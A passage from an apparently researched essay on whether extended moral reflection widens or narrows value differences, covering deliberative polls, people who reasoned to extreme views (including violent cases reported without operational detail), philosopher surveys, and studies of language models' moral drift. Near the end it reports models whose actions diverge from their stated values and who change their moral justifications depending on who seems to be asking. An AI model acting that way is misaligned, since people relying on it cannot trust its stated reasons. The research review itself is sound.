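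Fishkin and colleagues aren't troubled that the opinions reverted. Participants went home to their usual friends and news sources in the middle of an election campaign, and memories fade. The researchers regard the opinions at the end of the weekend as the considered ones, which is reasonable if the purpose is to find out what an informed public would recommend. But we would also expect the gap to shrink for a weekend and then reopen if participants had been influenced mainly by their surroundings, and had swapped one set of influences for another when they went home.

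### What separates Boulder from Dallas

In Colorado, like-minded people talked to each other, while the Dallas groups were mixed and had balanced materials, experts and trained moderators. We can't tell from comparing the two how much each of these differences contributed.

Privacy can't account for the difference, since people in Colorado became more extreme even when they gave their opinions anonymously. Information alone doesn't seem to be enough either. Fishkin and colleagues cite earlier deliberative polls in which people who received only the information changed their opinions little or not at all. Expecting to explain oneself to others may help. Psychologists have found that people try harder to be accurate when they have to justify their judgments, and defending a view takes more work when the listener disagrees.

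*How Beliefs Persist Amid Controversy (2025)* describes several ways people hold on to a view they know millions reject. They may think that those who disagree are ignorant or biased, or that the question has no right answer. Ines could therefore spend a weekend with Tom, understand his position perfectly and give it no weight, especially if she thinks ethics is a matter of taste.

A cleaner test would randomly assign people to mixed or like-minded groups, give moderators and balanced materials to some groups of each kind, and track individual pairs of people. If mixed groups converged just as much without moderators, that would suggest the mix of people matters most, whereas the arguments would matter most if like-minded groups stopped polarizing when given balanced materials.

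### Growing up farther together

These results bear on CEV's condition that people had "grown up farther together", which doesn't specify who would grow up with whom. Fishkin and colleagues note that people mostly talk politics with those who share their views. If extrapolated people were as free to choose their company as real people are, they might form communities like Boulder and Colorado Springs, with agreement growing within each community and shrinking between them. The AI would then find few wishes that nearly all of humanity shared, even if each community was nearly unanimous on many.

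If the extrapolation mixed people as the organizers did in Dallas, it would probably find more agreement. But somebody would have to choose the mixture and the arguments for the briefing. Experts from both sides can check that a summary of the minimum wage debate is fair, but it is less clear who could do this for an argument about whether insects matter as much as people. Yudkowsky didn't want anyone to rig the procedure to produce agreement, and a mixture that reliably leads people to agree is hard to distinguish from rigging unless there is some independent reason to think it also makes them wiser.

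The reversal after ten months raises a related problem. Fishkin's participants had one set of opinions when they talked to a cross-section of the country and another after returning to their own circles. CEV could keep Ines and Tom in mixed company for ten thousand years. The gap between their values might stay small during that time but reopen if they lived apart again. The AI would have to decide which gap reflects what they really want.

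## People who reasoned their way to extreme views, and surveys of philosophers

The longest periods of reflection anyone can observe last a working lifetime. The evidence about them comes from biographies, court files and surveys of professional ethicists.

Some people think their way to views that horrify their neighbors. *Reflective radicalization* means reaching an extreme position mainly through sustained reasoning from premises that many others share. "Extreme" means far from what most people believed at the time, and an extreme view can be peaceful, or correct. A life is good evidence of reflective radicalization if it passes four tests:

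- Many people who never became extreme accept the same premises. Otherwise the person may have started far from everyone else and simply stayed there.
- The person recorded the reasoning, preferably before acting on it, because people misremember what they used to think.
- The endpoint was extreme for its time.
- Similar people thought about the same premises and ended up elsewhere. Without them, there is no gap to measure.

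Nobody asked any of these people a hundred moral questions beforehand, so we can't calculate R even for a life that passes all four tests.

### Benjamin Lay

Benjamin Lay, who was born in England in about 1682 and later moved to Pennsylvania, was one of the first people to campaign against all slavery. Healey (2018), reviewing Marcus Rediker's biography *The Fearless Benjamin Lay*, describes him as a vegetarian Quaker of very short stature who lived in a cave for his last 25 years and shocked people with guerrilla theater. At a Quaker meeting in 1738, he ran a sword through a hollowed-out book that hid a bladder of red juice, splashing the people sitting nearby with fake blood.

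Lay shared his fellow Quakers' beliefs that there was something of God in everyone, that violence was wrong, and that people should treat others as they would want to be treated. He concluded from these premises that no Quaker could own a slave, and argued for this at length in a book that called slaveholders apostates. According to Reading Religion's *The Fearless Benjamin Lay*, Benjamin Franklin printed the book but left his name off the title page, and the most powerful Quaker of the day placed a notice in a local paper condemning it. Various Quaker groups expelled Lay four times. The last of them reversed its decision in 2018.

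Lay clearly passes the tests for shared premises, recorded reasoning and an extreme endpoint. It is less clear that reasoning was what mainly changed his mind, since the Abolition Seminar dates his passionate opposition to slavery to a trip to Barbados. But other Quakers lived in Barbados and kept slaves, so seeing slavery there wasn't enough to turn everyone against it.

The Quakers who reached different views from Lay are also a poor comparison. Many of the richest had money invested in slavery, which gave them a reason to avoid thinking about his argument. Lay's views and the slaveholders' may have diverged because only Lay reflected.

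John Woolman, a younger Quaker whom Quaker Universalist Voice compares with Lay, is a better match. He also came to oppose slavery, and the two men hardly disagreed about whether it was wrong. Their manner was very different, though, as Woolman tried to persuade slaveholders gently, in private conversations.

Other Quakers eventually joined them. In 1758, the year before Lay died, the main Quaker meeting in Philadelphia decided to discipline members who bought or sold slaves, and in 1776 it banned members from owning them. The gap between Lay's view of slavery and other Quakers' views was huge in 1738 but had almost disappeared after 1776. Politics and war also influenced the Quakers' reforms, so reflection wasn't the only cause. Still, this looks more like a gap that widened and then closed than like permanent amplification.

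### The train to crazy town

Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good and then do it. Some of them say their own arguments have led them to conclusions they find alarming. *When to get off the train to crazy town* quotes Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, who compared the experience to riding a train.

Suppose Ines and Tom agree that people should help others when doing so takes little sacrifice. They decide that distance doesn't matter, so they give to malaria programs abroad. Perhaps distance in time doesn't matter either, and people who haven't been born yet count too. There could be vastly more people in the future than are alive now, so a tiny reduction in the risk of human extinction might do more good than curing malaria. This last step is the *astronomical waste argument*. In Cotra's train analogy, people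 who focus on present problems get off before they let this argument override all their other priorities, while those who focus on the long term stay on, and there may be further stops.

A further stop, well past where most people get off, might involve a stranger who offers to save a quadrillion lives in exchange for Tom's savings. If Tom thinks there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that the stranger is telling the truth, the offer is worth a thousand lives on average, far more than the money could otherwise save.

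These accounts pass the tests better than Lay's life does. Effective altruists have published their premises and every step of the argument, and people who started with the same premises have stopped at different points along it. They seem to differ in how much strangeness they will tolerate, which is one of the differences in temperament that could matter repeatedly.

A small difference in what people believe can lead to a large difference in what they do. Suppose Ines is 60% confident that preventing extinction should take priority over malaria programs, and Tom is 40% confident. If each funds only the cause they think more likely to deserve priority, Ines gives everything to preventing extinction and Tom gives everything to malaria programs. If they instead divide their money in proportion to their confidence, 80% of their spending matches. In *The train to crazy town*, Chappell (2026)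 recommends *worldview diversification*, which means dividing resources among several moral outlooks. He also distinguishes ideal theory from imperfect practice, so a person can follow an argument to its conclusion without staking everything on it. Ines and Tom's values are equally far apart under either spending rule, so someone who looked only at their donations could easily mistake a change of rule for amplification or convergence of their values.

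### The group around Ziz LaSota

Some of Yudkowsky's readers formed the rationalist community, which tries to improve human reasoning and worries about risks from AI. Ziz LaSota moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2016 to be near it, and later fell out with its leading organizations. Outsiders call the people around her Zizians, but they don't use this name or regard themselves as a group with a leader. The Independent's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* describes them as highly intelligent young computer scientists who appear to share radical beliefs about veganism, animal rights, gender identity and AI.

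Investigators have linked the group to six deaths since 2022, including those of two of its own members. In February 2026, seven people with ties to the group were in jail in three states, and none of their cases had gone to trial. The main cases now stand as follows:

- Prosecutors have not charged LaSota with any of the killings. She has pleaded not guilty to a federal charge of possessing guns and ammunition as a fugitive. At a hearing on November 12, 2026, she asked to represent herself, as Moise (2026), in *Jack „Ziz” LaSota susține că este abuzat în închisoare*, reports from The Baltimore Banner's coverage.
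- In June 2026, Pennsylvania prosecutors charged Michelle Zajko with murdering her parents in 2022. She maintained her innocence in a letter in 2025. WHYY's *Delco DA charges woman allegedly tied to extremist Zizian group with murder* quotes the district attorney as saying that he has no "smoking gun" but many smaller pieces of evidence.
- Teresa Youngblut has pleaded not guilty to murdering David Maland, a Border Patrol agent, during a traffic stop in Vermont in January 2025. She could face the death penalty. Keays (2026), in *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*, reports that the court held its first hearing in over a year in September 2026 and scheduled another for November 23. Her lawyers dispute the official account of why agents stopped and approached the car, according to NEPM's *New court filing raises questions about lead-up to fatal shooting* (2026).
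- In California, a trial over a 2022 attack on a landlord is due to start in January 2027. An attacker killed the landlord in January 2025, and prosecutors have charged another associate of the group with his murder.

The reasoning most often attributed to the group concerns threats. A blackmailer who can predict how his victims will respond won't threaten someone who would never pay, so it can be better to be a person who always refuses, even though paying would do less harm once a threat has arrived. Many rationalists accept some version of this. According to *The Zizians*, an anonymous and hostile account, the group extended it to every conflict and concluded that it is never right to surrender, because anyone who gives in has chosen to be the kind of person whom others can coerce.

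This extension is a mistake even by the original argument's standards, because refusing helps only if it makes the other side back down. Suppose giving in loses 10 units of value and fighting loses 100. Always refusing then loses less on average only if it prevents more than 90% of threats. It might deter some blackmailers, but it won't deter a police officer with a warrant.

Thousands of people have read the same arguments and would still obey the police, so many similar people reached different conclusions. The problem is the record of the members' reasoning, because a hostile summary is weak evidence of what they believed. Even if the summary is accurate, no court has established who committed most of these acts, let alone that a theory about blackmail led to them.

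### The Palm Springs attack

On May 17, 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus, 25, bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The explosion killed him, injured other people and wrecked the clinic, but damaged no embryos. According to an affidavit described by the Department of Justice, he attacked the clinic because he believed that nobody should be born without their consent and that it is best not to exist.

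Authorities later arrested a second man, Daniel Park, and alleged that he had helped Bartkus prepare. They said the two had connected in fringe online forums over their shared opposition to procreation (Ding, Tucker and Offenhartz, 2025, *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber*). Park died in custody weeks after his arrest (Straight Arrow News, *Fertility clinic bombing suspect dies in federal custody*). Because both men are dead, no criminal trial will test the allegations against Park or the official account of Bartkus's motives.

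The philosopher David Benatar defends *antinatalism*, the view that it is wrong to have children. He starts from the common intuition that people have a duty not to create a child who would suffer terribly, but no duty to create a happy one. He explains this difference by arguing that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody misses out on it. He concludes that anyone who comes into existence is worse off than if they never had. But he also thinks death harms people who already exist, so he doesn't conclude that anyone should kill them.

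The FBI's summary of Bartkus's writings, as reported by ASIS International, contains a similar idea, that having children only exposes more people to suffering and death. Like the negative utilitarian's preference for an empty universe, this takes a widely shared dislike of suffering much further than most people would. But it doesn't imply support for a bombing, which makes existing people suffer without their consent. The public record contains very little of the reasoning that would have to connect Bartkus's belief to the attack, so the attack is a much weaker case of reflective radicalization than it may seem from his ideology.

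### Isolation, pressure, illness and selection

Isolated people don't hear objections, so their reasoning can go wrong for a long time before anyone points it out. Friends of the two people in the car in Vermont said both had cut off contact, one of them more than a year before the shooting. The prosecutor in Pennsylvania said Zajko became estranged from her parents in 2022, the year she became involved with the group. But extreme views can also cause isolation, as when the Quakers expelled Lay for what he said about slavery.

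Pressure from a group could have a similar effect, as when the discussions in Colorado made like-minded people more extreme. Asterisk's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* counts perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs in the rationalist community, some of which seem to have done no harm. The whole community had access to the same arguments. If the arguments alone were enough to produce these beliefs, we would expect many people to have reached them on their own. We might also expect former members to keep their views after leaving, unlike the people in the Dallas experiment, whose opinions mostly reverted once they went home. Nobody seems to have collected this evidence, and people who take strange arguments unusually seriously may also be more likely to join small groups.

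Mental illness is harder to assess from outside. In March 2026, a judge agreed to have LaSota's competency to stand trial evaluated, but that evaluation concerns whether she can follow the case and help with her defense now. It doesn't show why she formed her beliefs years earlier. It would also be circular to infer illness from the strangeness of a conclusion, since some of Lay's contemporaries thought he was insane. Sleep deprivation is easier to connect to bad reasoning. LaSota promoted a practice in which people tried to sleep with half of the brain at a time, and exhausted people judge arguments poorly. If this affected members' beliefs, their lives are even less informative about idealized reflection, in which people would presumably be well rested.

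These cases are all famous because they are extreme. Suppose 100,000 people study the same moral arguments for years, and their views shift by random amounts that follow a bell curve. About six will shift by more than four standard deviations. Those six might end up in the newspapers, but the rest wouldn't. Meanwhile, something everyone shares could be bringing most pairs of people closer together. Studying only the six is like grouping students by their eventual verdicts, as Holyoak and Simon did, and then finding that the groups disagree.

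Selection affects our view of Lay too. Biographers write about him because he turned out to be right. The eighteenth century must also have had many stubborn pamphleteers who reasoned carefully to conclusions that nobody has adopted since, but most of their lives have not been written about.

These cases show that people who accept common premises can end up with extreme views, but not how often this happens or whether reasoning caused it. Lay and the effective altruists left the best records of their reasoning, and neither case involves anything like the violence that made the other two famous.

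### Refusing to act on arguments one cannot refute

One way to avoid reasoning oneself into something terrible is not to act on every argument that seems convincing. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Alexander (2019) recalls a friend's complaint that too few people have the basic skill of believing arguments. The friend thought people should accept the conclusion of a valid argument even when they don't like it. Alexander agreed at first, but decided a few hours later that this would be a terrible idea.

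Alexander's reason is that a skilled arguer can make false claims sound convincing to people who know less. He describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history to fit his theories about planetary catastrophes, and finding him persuasive. Alexander then found the critics persuasive, and then the replies to the critics. Since he was going to be convinced either way, being convinced was very weak evidence that a claim was true, and he decided to trust the historians.

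We can put numbers on this. Suppose a surprising claim has a 1% chance of being true, and Ines would find the case for it convincing 80% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false. After she hears the case and finds it convincing, the chance that the claim is true is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.8}{0.01 \times 0.8 + 0.99 \times 0.6} \approx 1.3\%$$

Ines would be foolish to reorganize her life around the argument, even if she can't find the flaw. Someone who is better at telling good arguments from bad ones should be more willing to follow them. If Ines were fooled by only 1% of false claims, the same argument would raise the chance that its conclusion is true to about 45%.

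If everyone adopts this policy, their differences will mostly persist. The policy keeps people from the worst conclusions, but it also preserves any errors they share. A slaveholding Quaker who read Lay's book and couldn't answer it could have used the policy to justify keeping his slaves, since nearly everyone he respected disagreed with Lay. Alexander thinks that people who take arguments seriously are more likely to become terrorists or believe in quack medicine, but that only they can discover when something everybody takes for granted is wrong.

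A more selective policy would demand much stronger arguments for harming someone than for giving something up. Lay urged slaveholders to stop hurting people and give up what they gained from it, so under this policy they could have acted on his argument fairly readily. An argument for bombing a clinic would have to be much stronger. One drawback is that the policy would also have made people slow to support a slave revolt. Another is that it depends on agreement about what counts as harm. An antinatalist may regard every birth as a serious harm, so the policy works only if people start from an ordinary idea of harm and are slow to let arguments change it.

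Alexander could defer to historians, but it is less obvious whom to trust about ethics. The closest equivalent is moral philosophers, who disagree with each other.

### Where professional philosophers end up

In 2009, David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed 931 philosophers at 99 departments on 30 philosophical questions (Bourget and Chalmers 2014). Their 2020 follow-up, reported in *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023), covered 1,785 philosophers and 100 questions. These surveys have an advantage over the biographies because nobody chose the participants for having extreme views.

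One question was about which general approach to ethics the philosophers favored. Consequentialists judge actions by their results. Deontologists think some duties hold even when breaking them would have better results. Virtue ethicists start from what a person of good character would do. The table shows the share who accepted or leaned toward each approach.

| Approach | 2009 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
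| Virtue ethics | 18% | 37% |
| Deontology | 26% | 32% |
| Consequentialism | 24% | 31% |

Virtue ethics went from the least popular of the three to the most popular. But the increases in all three rows are partly due to how Bourget and Chalmers counted. In 2009, they put anyone who accepted a combination of approaches under "other", along with people who were undecided or rejected all three. This category made up 32% of the total. The 2020 figures count a philosopher under every approach she favors, and they add up to 100% only by coincidence. Daily Nous' *What Philosophers Believe* also warns against comparing the two years directly, because the survey population changed. Some of the apparent shift may come from asking different philosophers.

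Decades of professional reflection have not produced agreement. Among the 630 philosophers who favored just one of the three approaches in 2009, two people picked at random would favor different ones 66% of the time. If each philosopher had chosen an approach at random, the figure would be 67%.

The survey did not record how far apart these philosophers started. If two of them would have disagreed 66% of the time as first-year students, R is 1 and their differences stayed the same size. If they would have disagreed only 33% of the time, perhaps because most of them arrived as consequentialists, R is 2. A group that started evenly divided could not have moved further apart on this question.

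Philosophers also aren't a random sample of the people who start studying philosophy. According to Daily Nous, 53% of the philosophers surveyed in 2020 supported socialism and almost 30% supported capitalism. Philosophy may have moved them to the left, or people on the left may have been more likely to become philosophers.

In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers also collected information on how philosophers' views had changed since 2009. Following the same people removes the problem of a changing population, but most of them had already been thinking about ethics for years when they first answered. Totals can also hide changes. If a hundred deontologists became consequentialists and as many consequentialists became deontologists, the totals would stay the same.

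A better study would survey students before their first philosophy class and again every few years, even if they leave the subject. It would cover particular cases as well as general approaches, and repeat some questions after a week or two to measure how much answers vary without further reflection.

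## Repeated moral reasoning in language models

Unlike the philosophers in those surveys, a language model can start its reasoning over as often as a researcher likes, from the same text or from two texts that differ by a comma. The researcher can therefore make the comparison between two copies of Ines. Models normally choose each word partly at random, so repeated runs from the same text also show how much the result depends on chance.

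Many studies don't use this advantage. They follow one run and measure how far the model's values moved from start to finish, but testing for amplification requires measuring the distance between runs.

### Change within a single run

*The Staircase of Ethics* (Wu, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 3,302 moral dilemmas, each of which escalates over five steps. In one example, someone who badly needs money finds a wallet. A stranger who doesn't seem to recognize it then claims it, and later pulls a knife. At each step, the model saw the earlier steps and its own previous choices, then chose between two actions that served different values, such as care, fairness or loyalty. A score from −0.5 to 0.5 recorded how often the model chose the actions that served a given value.

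The models mostly kept the direction of their preferences, but the strengths changed. Gemini's preference for fairness rose from 0.026 at the first step to 0.182 at the fifth, and GPT-4o's aversion to liberty weakened from −0.232 to −0.164. Every model's preference for care stayed between 0.13 and 0.24. The main exception was sanctity, where most models' preferences weakened or reversed. Claude's went from 0.02 to −0.083, though 0.02 is so close to neutral that a small change can reverse it.

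The fifth dilemma differs from the first, so a model could answer it differently without any change in its values. Wu and colleagues found better evidence of path dependence when they varied how they presented the dilemmas. Models that saw all five steps at once tended to stick rigidly to one principle, such as utilitarianism, while models that saw each step in isolation favored care and were less consistent.

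In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models the same questions before and after they debated or read long texts. After ten rounds of debate about moral dilemmas and safety, GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated answers and Claude 4 Sonnet changed 24.9%. Reading had a smaller effect, and the largest shift was in Grok 4, which changed 27.2% of its answers to political questions after reading long political texts. Removing the sentences most relevant to a question didn't consistently reduce the shift, so the models weren't simply responding to arguments about that question.

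These are also changes within a run, and they could bring two reasoners closer together or move them further apart. Suppose Ines has a 55% chance of switching her answer to a yes-or-no question and Tom has a 25% chance, independently of each other. Just over half the time, exactly one of them will switch, which leaves them agreeing if they started out disagreeing and disagreeing if they started out agreeing.

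### Debates over everyday dilemmas

Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had models debate 1,000 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Two models gave verdicts simultaneously, read each other's explanations and gave verdicts again, for up to four rounds. This setup lets us measure the gap between two reasoners.

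| Pair | Disagreed in round 1 | Disagreed at the end | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 | 33.9% | 9.4% | 0.28 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47.0% | 11.5% | 0.24 |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 46.4% | 17.4% | 0.38 |

This is weaker evidence of convergence than it looks, because each debate stopped as soon as the models agreed. An agreement could never turn back into a disagreement, so R couldn't exceed 1.

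GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in only 3.1% of its debates with Claude, while Claude changed its own in 28.2%. When the models took turns, though, GPT-4.1 conceded much more easily. About 90% of its debates with Claude ended in the first round when Claude spoke first, compared with 40% when GPT-4.1 did. In debates among all three models, when GPT-4.1 spoke first and Claude last, GPT-4.1 steered over 70% of dilemmas to the verdict that the poster wasn't at fault. That effect disappeared when Claude spoke second.

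The order effects in people came from changing the order of the cases, whereas here they came from changing whose verdict came first on the same case. A model that copies the previous speaker will reach agreement quickly without weighing anything. There is some evidence that the models' reasons converged too. In debates that moved from disagreement to agreement, the overlap between the values the two models cited rose by 30% to 60%, compared with 6% to 17% in debates that never reached agreement. But Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each experiment only once, so their results don't show how often the same two models would reach the same verdict if the experiment were repeated.

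### Many runs with the same destination

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, released with the model in May 2025, describes a "spiritual bliss" attractor state in conversations between two copies of the model. According to the summary in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026), the copies went from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols in more than 90% of the conversations.

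One proposed explanation is that each copy returns a slightly intensified version of the other's positive tendencies. If so, a small bias grew enormously within each run, but it grew in the same direction almost every time, and the runs ended close together. These conversations weren't moral arguments, and the copies had no initial difference in values, but the conversations do show that chance doesn't have to make runs diverge, even when each run ends far from where it began.

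In their own experiment, Ko and Geiping had copies of the same model debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, then compared the texts across models. The texts started out similar but separated by model, while repeated runs of one model returned to similar regions. To measure the separation, Ko and Geiping divided the average squared distance to the nearest other model's final responses by the spread of a model's own final responses around their average. All eight models scored above 1, which they took as separation. The separation is weaker than this suggests, because two responses drawn from a single model would be about 2 apart on this measure, and only three of the eight models scored clearly above 2.

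The distances also reflect style as much as opinion. Claude Haiku, for example, often commented on the conversation itself. When the copies had no side to defend, their stances settled at different levels for different models but didn't become steadily more extreme.

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models rewrite their own standing instructions in 54 runs, each starting from a blank page. Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared in most runs of every model. The values in two runs of the same model overlapped by 59% on average, compared with 48% for runs of two different models. Most of the difference between runs of different models therefore also appeared between runs of the same model.

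Some runs never settled. Asked to make itself happier, Gemini 3 Pro called itself the Weaver, then decided that a tapestry can't grow and became the Gardener. It gave up the Gardener because of the burden of responsibility, and later returned to the Weaver. This resembles the endless cycle that one LessWrong reader imagined, in which every step seems to be an improvement. The distance between this run and another would depend partly on when someone stopped each one.

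### Nearly identical starts

*Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions* (Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim, 2026) is the most direct test of sensitivity. Committees of five AI agents discussed 12 policy scenarios, each with three options, for 20 rounds. In one set of experiments, the researchers removed all randomness, so exact reruns gave identical results. They gave the committees 20 versions of each scenario with the same meaning but slightly different wording or formatting. In nearly every scenario, the committees' preferences across the versions moved apart over the rounds, and the final recommendation often changed.

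Some of that sensitivity existed before any discussion, but recommendations generally varied less when the agents judged independently. The agents' memory of earlier arguments seems to contribute to the variation. In related experiments on commercial models, cutting that memory from 15 arguments to three slowed the divergence in all four scenarios.

Those commercial models also gave different results when the wording was identical. In one scenario, the distance between runs grew by about 2% a round for committees that used a single model and about 10% for committees that mixed models. Between rounds 3 and 20, the distance grew to about 1.5 times its initial size for single-model committees and about 5 times for mixed ones. Shimao and colleagues don't claim to have proved chaos in the mathematical sense, and the growth can't continue indefinitely because the distance between preferences over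 three options has a maximum.

*Chaos in reason* (2026) describes how a tiny disturbance stays hidden while two runs choose the same words, then separates them quickly once one word differs. But two runs can use different words to reach the same conclusion. According to *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026), nobody has measured how fast small differences grow during text generation, and this remains an open problem.

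Shimao and colleagues measured distance between runs, but they varied the wording and kept the values the same. Their results are therefore evidence of path dependence rather than amplification.

### Different starting opinions

Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026), in *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, came closer to testing for amplification. They gave ten copies of one model different one-sentence personas and different opinions about subsidies for electric cars. Over 20 rounds, the copies either discussed the subject or only answered the same six questions again while able to see their own recent opinions. We can calculate R from the spread of opinions, which started at 0.47 on a scale from −1 to 1.

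| Model | Final spread without discussion | R | Final spread with discussion | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.34 |

The values of GPT-4.1 copies diverged when each copy reflected alone and converged when the copies talked to each other. The values of Claude Opus 5 copies converged in both cases. Whether reflecting alone amplified the differences therefore depended on the model, so we can't generalize about reflection from results on one model.

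The GPT-4.1 result is the clearest amplification in these studies, but it could partly be due to chance. Random, independent drift in each copy's opinion, with a standard deviation of about 0.37, would produce the same increase. Other results suggest a more systematic effect. In a discussion among copies with firmer opinions, the average opinion of the GPT-4.1 copies that supported subsidies rose from 0.67 to 0.91. When Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues divided copies into groups with a shared identity, GPT-4.1's spread rose to 0.58 even with discussion. However, no population that started out neutral became polarized on its own.

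The initial opinions were also far apart, and answering a questionnaire 20 times is hardly reflection. A test of Ines and Tom's situation would need two sets of moral values that differ on a few questions in a hundred, time to work through arguments, and several runs starting from each set.

In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) started agents with different values, such as openness to change or a preference for tradition and security. When they let the agents revise those values, the differences in the agents' scores on programming tasks narrowed. Two agents can get the same score while holding different values, so this result doesn't show that their values converged.

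### Assigned values and the model's own

If one model plays both Ines and Tom, their views may converge only because both personas drift back toward the opinions the model learned in training. Their R would then fall even though neither found the other's arguments convincing. Using different models doesn't fully solve this, because developers train them on much of the same text and reward them for similar behavior. Repeating an instruction can also produce convergence. In *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) found that a model's moral corrections stabilize over several rounds because the same instruction activates the same moral concepts each time.

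A model may also follow a persona without endorsing its values, or may never fully adopt them. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) reports that, by the stricter of two standards, only 1.9% of GPT-4o's personas drifted from the positions they showed in their first two conversations. But for every model tested, value combinations that were rare among the assigned profiles became more common in the final ones. Some personas may have departed from their assigned values before researchers began measuring drift. If so, a researcher who used the assigned values to calculate R would have the wrong starting gap.

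A model's stated values are an imperfect guide to its actions. In experiments by Geng and colleagues, debate changed 54.7% of GPT-5's stated answers and 40.6% of its actions, compared with 24.9% of Claude 4 Sonnet's stated answers and 40.0% of its actions. In one of Stroganov's runs, GPT-4o rewrote its instructions 101 times. He sampled 20 of GPT-4o's revisions, and for each one, a blind judge showed no reliable preference between the answers from before and after it. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that models' judgments about cases can contradict their stated principles, and that models change their moral justifications depending on who seems to be asking.

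Even two reasoners who really agree about a case can have different reasons, as Ines and Tom did when they agreed about who should get a scarce medicine. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon (2026) compared people and models on 500 moral questions and found that they often gave the same verdict for different reasons, such as harm or promise-keeping.
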